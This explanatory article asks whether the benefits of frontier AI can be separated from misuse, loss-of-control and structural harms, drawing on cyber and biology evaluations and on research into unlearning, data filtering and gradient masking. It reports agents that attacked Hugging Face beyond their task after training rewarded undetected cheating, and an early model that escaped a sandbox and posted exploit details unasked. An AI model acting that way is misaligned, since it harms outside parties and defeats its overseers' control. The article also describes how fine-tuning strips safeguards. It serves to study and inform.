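# Can the benefits of rapidly growing AI capabilities be separated from their graver harms?

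## What are the benefits and the graver harms, and what would separating them mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do a wide range of mental work may speed up medicine, science and economic growth. They may also help a few people kill a great many, or act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop, or leave most people with little say over how the world runs. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far anyone can have the benefits without the harms, and about what to do if this is only partly possible.

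In *The Costs of Caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper considered the objection that people with terminal illnesses cannot wait out a moratorium on AI development. About 150,000 people die each day, she wrote, and advanced enough medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. AI that could do their work might amount to hundreds of millions of them, and a cure expected in 2200 might then come within years. Piper had a personal stake because her grandparents were in their nineties, and fast progress might be their best chance of living much longer. She still favoured going slower because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed to her too high. In a footnote, she said this judgement assumes that people make little progress on building such systems safely. Separating the benefits from the harms would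 resolve her dilemma by making the medical advances possible without the risk of catastrophe.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the fuller accounts of the potential benefits. It covers five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, limited mainly by how long experiments take. He calls these educated guesses, and his company sells the technology, so they are better evidence of how large the hopes are than of what will happen. Present uses are more modest but already very widespread. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, reports that 700 million or more people use leading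 AI systems each week and notes useful applications in healthcare, research and education.

Both the hopes and the fears about AI mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A model stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it.

### Three routes to grave harm

AI already causes many problems, including fraud and fabricated answers. The graver harms are those that are very large or impossible to undo: mass-casualty attacks, loss of control over AI systems, and a lasting loss of human power.

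In *misuse*, a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 took a system for designing non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and spread these chemicals to use them as weapons, but the case illustrates a *dual-use capability*, one that serves both useful and harmful ends. Coding is a more everyday example, since a model that writes working code can also help write malware.

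In *loss of control*, an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, even if no person wishes any harm. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the cyberattacks went beyond the agents' assigned task. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a worse case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems available then lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the attack. The attack doesn't refute their judgment, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. It was a fairly alarming example of the milder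 form of loss of control.

*Structural harm* comes from the combined effects of many uses of AI that each go as intended, so it can occur without malice or malfunction. Suppose every firm in an economy replaces staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. The systems all work and every manager has a lawful reason, but most people may still end up without wages and the bargaining power that came with them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offer a historical parallel in the European railways before 1914. The trains ran as they should, but their interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent view, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the First World War.

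How a harm arises determines which safeguards can work, because it determines where they have to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks in roughly this way, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. When the adversary is a user, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious ones, or give access only to people it has vetted. These measures don't help when the problem lies in the model, since a hospital that passes every check can still run a system that acts against the hospital's wishes. The remedies in that case are better training and oversight, along with a practice the paper borrows from computer security, which is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access.

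Refusals and containment don't prevent structural harm, because it can arise without a malicious request to refuse or a rogue system to contain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in many situations, changing one actor's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. For example, a firm that declines to automate may lose out to firms that do. Rules that bind everyone might help, but a single developer cannot make them, which is partly why Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper.

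Some real cases will involve more than one route to harm. A misaligned system, one that acts against its developer's intent, might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. A more awkward case is a dictator or company using an AI it controls to seize power. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists this as a separate danger. It is misuse, but whoever is misusing the system can also switch off its safeguards.

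Protecting against one route to harm can also open another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make a system act in line with human goals, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a terrorist. They also hold that alignment need not have this effect in principle. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that restricting powerful AI to a few organizations might help contain a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) but would concentrate the market. Concentrated power is among the structural harms that worry them most.

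Many safeguards also depend on users reaching the model through its developer. But anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then run and alter the model themselves. Bengio and colleagues say such models have large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. However, no one can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where nobody is monitoring.

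### Separation as a matter of degree

*Separation* means getting most of a capability's benefit while removing most of its severe harm. Safeguards can achieve this to different degrees, which are easier to describe with some notation.

Take every available policy, from unrestricted release to a total ban, and picture each as a point with two coordinates, the benefit it yields and the risk of grave harm it carries. For any level of risk r, let B(r) be the most benefit that a policy can attain without going above r. Let Bmax be the most benefit attainable when risk is no object. The *cost of separation* at r is then

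C(r) = 1 − B(r)/Bmax

or, in words, the share of the benefit that people give up to bring the risk down to r. As r rises the cost can fall or stay level but never go up, because any policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. If the cost stays close to zero even at a very low r, separation is nearly complete. For comparison, imagine that the only available control is a throttle, so that half as much AI brings half the benefit and half the risk. Removing 90% of the risk then costs 90% of the benefit, and nobody has separated anything.

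This example and its numbers are invented. A government is deciding how to release a model that is very good at biology. The government scores benefit out of 100 and measures risk as the added yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack.

| Policy (invented) | Benefit | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone, no safeguards | 100 | 1.0% |
| Open to anyone, model refuses dangerous requests | 90 | 0.3% |
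| Refusals for the public, full access for vetted laboratories | 96 | 0.3% |
| Vetted laboratories only | 40 | 0.1% |
| No release | 0 | 0% |

Here Bmax is 100. If the government will tolerate a risk of 0.3%, the best it can do is 96, so separation loses 1 − 96/100, or 4%, of the benefit. A throttle alone would have lost 70%. If the government will tolerate only 0.1%, it has to fall back on the vetted laboratories, and the loss rises to 60%. The claim that "the benefits can be separated from the harms" is therefore true of this model at 0.3% and mostly false at 0.1%, and it means little unless the level of risk is specified. The loss also depends on the techniques available. If nobody had thought of giving vetted laboratories their own tier of access, the loss at 0.3% would have been 10% with the same model.

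Nobody can fill in such a table for a real frontier model with any confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject any attempt to weigh probabilities of AI catastrophe against benefits. They argue that forecasters have no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to reason from, and that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits people forgo when a policy restricts AI. This is a serious objection to computing C(r) to the nearest per cent and legislating on it. The definition is still useful for checking claims, because anyone who says a safeguard sacrifices little benefit has to say how much is lost and how much risk remains.

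A single figure for risk also hides the different ways harm can arise. Restricting the invented model to vetted laboratories cuts the risk of an attack, but it may also give those laboratories a lasting advantage over everyone else, which the table leaves out. The riskiest policy in the example is also the most beneficial, but this need not be true in general. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, in which case some safeguards would add at least as much benefit as they take away.

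### Separating by kind and separating by time

Separation by kind can draw a line between capabilities (a model that can design proteins but can't enhance a virus), between uses, between users, or between whole types of system. These lines can be hard to draw. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability outright would be ideal, but that it has so far proved technically elusive and may damage useful work too much to be practical.

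Separation by time means having defences ready before a dangerous capability arrives. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, described the idea in a talk that Alexander Saeri wrote up as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023). Risk rises as models become more capable, peaks, and then falls as safety knowledge, defences and legal constraints catch up. Shortening the lag between a danger and adequate protection lowers the peak and brings the risk down sooner.

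In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for something like this in September 2026: slower growth in capabilities, to give risk prevention time to keep up. He thought that even "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that this is nearly enough. He believes that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

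If we picture policies as points, separating benefits from harms by kind means finding a better point among those available today, while separating them by time means waiting for better points to appear. The people Piper counted are among those harmed by the wait, and the wait is wasted if nobody builds the defences in the meantime.

### The main positions

Much of the disagreement is about which combinations of benefit and harm are possible, and the rest is about which of them to accept. Amodei believes that good combinations are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to build it. He expects very large benefits if developers and governments manage the risks, and he opposes a halt.

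In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), who reports their view in order to dispute it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

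The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that people also die during any delay, 170,000 a day by his figure, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to take decades to spread, which would give institutions time to adapt. They would put the main defences outside the model, such as better email filtering or tighter checks on the materials for bioweapons, and they prefer such resilience to restricting who may have AI.

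The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants developers to build powerful AI tools but not autonomous general systems. His proposal depends on how much of the hoped-for benefit these tools can deliver by themselves.

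## Why do the same capabilities do both good and harm?

Developers train a frontier model on an enormous range of text and code, then on practice tasks such as programming problems. This training gives the model broad skills, such as reading code, planning experiments and finding the argument that will persuade a given reader, rather than separate skills for beneficial and harmful uses. Whoever uses the model decides what to apply those skills to.

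Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties this to scaling laws, the pattern by which models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. He says that general cognitive capability improves, and he lists programming, biology, physics, finance and law as fields where models have got better. If models improve across the board, dangerous skills will arrive with the useful ones unless someone works to keep them out. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says a model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help with experiments that create harmful pathogens. He concludes that nobody can minimise risk and maximise legitimate usefulness at once. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much legitimate usefulness would be lost by reducing risk only part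 of the way.

### Software flaws

Suppose a program sets aside enough memory for a 50-character name and never checks how long the name is. A longer name will overwrite whatever is in the neighbouring memory. Someone who wants to repair the program and someone who wants to break into it both first have to notice the missing check. The repairer then adds the check, which may take one line, while the attacker has to work out exactly which overlong name will make the computer run the attacker's own commands.

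Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which attackers and defenders both do, from exploit development, the attacker's further step. Exploit development can help defenders too, because a working exploit is good evidence that a suspected flaw is real. Software maintainers have limited time for false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks that skill at writing exploits is part of why one recent model raises so few of them. A developer who held back that skill to stop attackers would therefore probably make the model less useful to defenders as well.

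Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and could often turn them into working exploits.

Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained the model's hacking skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. The difference matters because ordinary programming practice involves a lot of bug-hunting, which a company could include in training without "explicitly" training the model to hack. Anthropic describes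 its training data only in broad terms, so outsiders can't check either version. The company's index of general capability provides some evidence for its explanation, since it rises faster starting with this model. Jumps in general ability and hacking in the same model are what one would expect if general improvements produced the hacking skills, but they don't prove it.

The gain in hacking was also uneven. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record rose 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic was offering partners up to $100 million in free usage at the time, and earlier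 models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. They had reportedly already run other AI scanners on the code.

The clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, the step that matters more to attackers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. In an earlier project with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a follow-up test, using four distinct bugs, although Anthropic had first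 removed some of the browser's normal defences.

Outside testing supports the broad claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

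These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given network access. The Decoder reports that the Institute is now building harder tests with active defences. The current tests do not show how the model would perform against a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

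### Biology

Results on biology knowledge tests are similar to the cyber results. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, while experts who took the same test averaged 0.221. This level of knowledge would be useful to both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how close the two uses can be. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has an exercise in designing RNA sequences from a small set of experimental measurements. It has given the exercise to 57 specialists from the American labour market since 2018. Anthropic uses it as an early warning that a model may be able to design dangerous biological sequences. Mythos Preview scored in the top quarter of the human range but did not beat the best person. It would be hard to divide that score between skill at designing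 gene therapies and skill at designing weapons.

Not every dangerous skill improves along with a model's other skills. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at designing DNA fragments that could evade gene synthesis companies' screening, even though it did better on most other biology tests.

Doing well on a test is also very different from getting results in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure how much language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants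 received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant could complete three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Researchers use the kind of virus particle made in the trial to deliver gene therapies. Four participants with AI help (5.2% of their group) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant.

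The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect might be a modest hindrance or more than a doubling. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

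The trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a good deal since. Anthropic ran a newer trial for the April 2026 release, but it involved only written work, not lab work. Biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Each group had only ten or twelve people, so the differences between models are uncertain, and the worse result for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 is presumably due to chance. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic adds that there is a significant gap between writing even a perfect one and carrying it out in a lab.

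### From a capability to a harm

These results support the more hopeful argument that a capability alone does not cause harm. For a biological attack to succeed, someone has to want it, form a sound plan, obtain the materials, do the lab work and get past whatever defences exist. If any of these is missing, the attack fails, so people may be able to prevent the harm without changing the model.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of forming a sound plan, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of doing the bench work and a 50% chance of getting past the defences. The chance of success is the product:

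0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%

A new model raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, which raises the overall chance to 0.9%. Suppliers then start checking their customers, which halves the chance of getting the materials. The overall chance falls to 0.45%, lower than before the model existed, without anyone giving up any use of the model.

The argument is sound, and it explains why excellent test scores and a null trial result can both be accurate. But it is weaker if a model helps with several steps at once. If the same model also helps the attacker with the lab work and doubles the chance of success there, the overall chance rises back to 0.9% despite the suppliers' checks. Screening DNA orders is one safeguard that still appears to work. Mythos Preview could design fragments that worked or fragments that evaded screening, but it could not reliably design fragments that did both.

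Cyberattacks have fewer steps to block. An attacker needs no pathogen or laboratory, and the model supplies the hands-on skill. Attempts are also easy to repeat. If each independent attempt succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview's first runs at the 32-step network did, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real defenders would make later attempts harder once they spotted the first, which is why weak defences matter so much here. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a tool for finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and that much depends on whether defenders use it first.

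An essay in the Breakthrough Journal takes the sceptical case further. Its two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of technologies such as nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They want people to examine how AI could actually lead to catastrophe. They say new risks usually resemble old ones more than anyone admits, and the remedies are closer at hand. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but they reject the preoccupation with systems that go wrong by themselves. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and they note that every high-profile incident involved models in tests meant to push their limits.

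The evidence on biology so far mostly supports their view. The pathway to harm is long, and in the one large trial novices failed along most of it, with or without AI. The evidence on cyber supports their view less well. Their explanation of the Hugging Face attack is persuasive. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and put the agents in a poorly secured environment. But the attack breached Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face was not part of the test. It also happened without a malicious person, and the need for one is supposed to be one of the steps that protect everyone.

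Much also depends on the assumption of "reasonable safeguards". Casper says that about 15,000 models that users have altered to remove their refusals are available online, and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months. The sceptics are right to ask for specific pathways to harm, but in cyber a good part of the pathway has now been demonstrated.

### Where good and harmful uses are most entangled

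Autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without supervision, is probably the hardest capability to separate from its dangers. People want it because they no longer have to check each step, but without those checks a mistake or a misaligned action can go far before anyone notices. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but thinks it likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secure computer environment and notify the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

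Persuasion may also be among the capabilities whose benefits and harms are hardest to separate, though this is a guess based on how it works. An honest charity appeal and a fraudulent one can use the same techniques, and a message can affect its reader without a further step such as laboratory work.

Cyber comes next, and its activities differ widely in how often they have benign uses. In its monitoring, Anthropic treats finding flaws as having frequent benign uses, developing exploits as having some, and building computer worms as having hardly any. Benefit and harm therefore overlap mostly in the early steps that defenders and attackers share. A developer can't remove a model's ability to do those steps without losing much of the benefit.

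Beneficial and harmful knowledge are about as hard to separate in biology as in cybersecurity, but there are more places to intervene in the physical world. This assessment is less certain for biology because, as Casper notes, there is less open research on biological and chemical attacks than on cyberattacks, and no major incident to learn from.

Some requests about chemical weapons are easy to handle. Anthropic blocks a category of high-priority material that it considers to have no dual use, and withholding it sacrifices very little benefit. The general chemistry around it is harder to restrict because it has both beneficial and harmful uses, as shown by the drug-design system that produced nerve agents.

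## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model that keeps the useful knowledge?

The most direct way to separate benefits from harms by kind is to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests instead, and add classifiers, separate automated checks that flag dangerous questions and answers. As Anthropic points out, these measures guard against dangerous outputs but don't change the knowledge stored in the model, so a determined attacker may still get at it. They do even less for an open-weight model, whose users can remove them.

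Developers can try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, keep it out of the training text, or confine it to a part of the network that they later cut out. Much of the interest in acting during training comes from the weaknesses of erasing it afterward.

### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

*Unlearning* starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one about the unwanted topic and one about other things. RMU, a well-known method from 2024, trains the model a little further on both. This training pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise on text about the unwanted topic and holds it steady on other text. The aim is to make the model do badly on that topic and about as well as before on everything else. This takes little extra computing because nobody has to train a new model.

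The researchers who developed RMU also created WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that many later studies use. Its biology questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a middling result is weak evidence that a model knows anything dangerous. They made stricter versions of the test to address this.

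Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of *fine-tuning* (further training on a chosen set of text) could trivially undo unlearning. They designed their own method to survive hundreds of steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, later testers found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

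O'Brien's team also tested circuit breaking, a newer technique that scrambles a network's processing of harmful text. In ordinary tests it suppressed biothreat knowledge well, with only minor effects on general ability. But the suppression quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia articles. Text unrelated to biothreats can't have taught the model much about them, so the model had presumably kept the knowledge despite circuit breaking.

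### Filtering the training text

A model that never reads about a topic should have no knowledge of it to revive. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a huge collection of documents using a list of biothreat terms. A keyword search passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which let through more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then read the rest and discarded those it scored as hazardous, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search caught, about 8% of those in the main training stage. The researchers then trained new models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, giving every model the same total amount to read.

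The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP in which a model can't compare the options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above the models with circuit breaking. The researchers saw no net loss in performance on tests outside biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried something similar at Anthropic for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model they describe only as medium-sized. It scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for the same model trained without filtering. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin over random guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model scored so close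 to guessing that it had little measurable knowledge to lose.

The filtered model showed no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, or on harmless chemistry and biology questions. When the filter removed too much, it mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the weapons knowledge.

It was also hard to decide which documents to delete. Of the classifiers the researchers compared, a large model following written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

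Even a good filter makes many mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. At those rates, filtering a collection with 10,000 hazardous documents would remove about 12,500 harmless ones and miss 200 hazardous ones.

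Part of the waste comes from deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. If a news story about the war in Syria has a few lines on a skin disease, the model can skip those lines and learn from the rest.

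The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. It handled medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With both methods, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew.

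Filtering is also harder to undo than unlearning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filtering with less than $100 of computing.

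### Confining knowledge to a removable part

The hazardous documents that a filter misses may matter more in larger models, which can learn from fewer examples. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method to address this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The model reads the unwanted material, but the developer controls which parts of the network learn from it. Training changes a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text, in calculated directions called gradients. Blocking some of these changes keeps a topic out of most of the network.

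Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network, for instance 64 of the 4,096 units in one component of each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on clearly harmless text, they switch off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Uncertain text can change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there.

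Labelling mistakes do less damage under this method because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic mostly changes that part too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they cut out the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under one million tokens of Spanish.

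They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For any given level of other knowledge, including medicine and chemistry, their method removed more biology than filtering did. It took about 5% or 6% of the training compute, much more than running a filter takes. Restoring the biology took seven times as much fine-tuning as it did after RMU, but no more than it did after strict filtering. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore its precision. It also gives the developer two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without.

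Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. A developer could switch a module on only for users with a legitimate need. Roland and colleagues found that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one such model can approximate several models that were each trained with a different category of data filtered out. They call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

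As of October 2026, a search found no published tests of any of these methods on a frontier model. Token filtering and gradient masking both worked better as models grew, which is some reason for optimism. But the largest language model whose size is stated in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has.

Some frontier developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. Claude Mythos Preview's high virology score suggests that any filtering Anthropic did for that model left plenty of virology in the data.

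### Models of DNA and proteins

Specialised biological models are a useful second case because their developers usually release the parameters and have already used filtering as a safeguard. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. It can predict the effects of mutations and help design new genetic sequences. The scientists left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*.

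The exclusion had a clear effect. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does no better than chance on certain tasks involving viruses of complex organisms. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when researchers asked it to generate viruses that infect humans. It is less certain that the effect lasts. Maiwald and colleagues cite work in which other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the lost capability they restored, or how much the exclusion weakened the model on other tasks.

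Maiwald's team therefore trained their own protein models on data with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The models trained on the full data improved a good deal from the smallest size to the largest. The models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

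However, most of the damage fell on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost none. The average result could therefore be good even if the result for a particular virus was poor. Leaving this knowledge out also makes the model less useful to defenders, since people who design vaccines or track new variants want to know what mutations in viral proteins do.

Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance of even the largest model with about $80 of computing. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker would avoid the expense of assembling data that might slow down someone tampering with a language model. But the models needed data from a particular viral family to become good at it and learned little from other families, so controlling access to the most dangerous sequence data might help. The researchers caution that their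 tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### What removal cannot reach

A user can put the missing knowledge back by pasting it into the prompt or giving the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer from the summary of a biology paper. Filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the summary and fine-tuned the model.

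One argument is that a search tool makes the model less of a danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing when the model can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which a novice could not do. A capable model might also work out what it never learned. One reply, in the online discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, is that removal still helps because the model then needs much more computing to do the same thing. It might first have to take in millions of tokens of virology. This is a real obstacle, but it will probably matter less as computing gets cheaper.

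Skills are harder to remove than facts. If Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, as Anthropic says, there is no separate set of hacking documents to delete. A cybersecurity module could hold specialised knowledge of attacks, but a model that is good at debugging would still find flaws with the module switched off.

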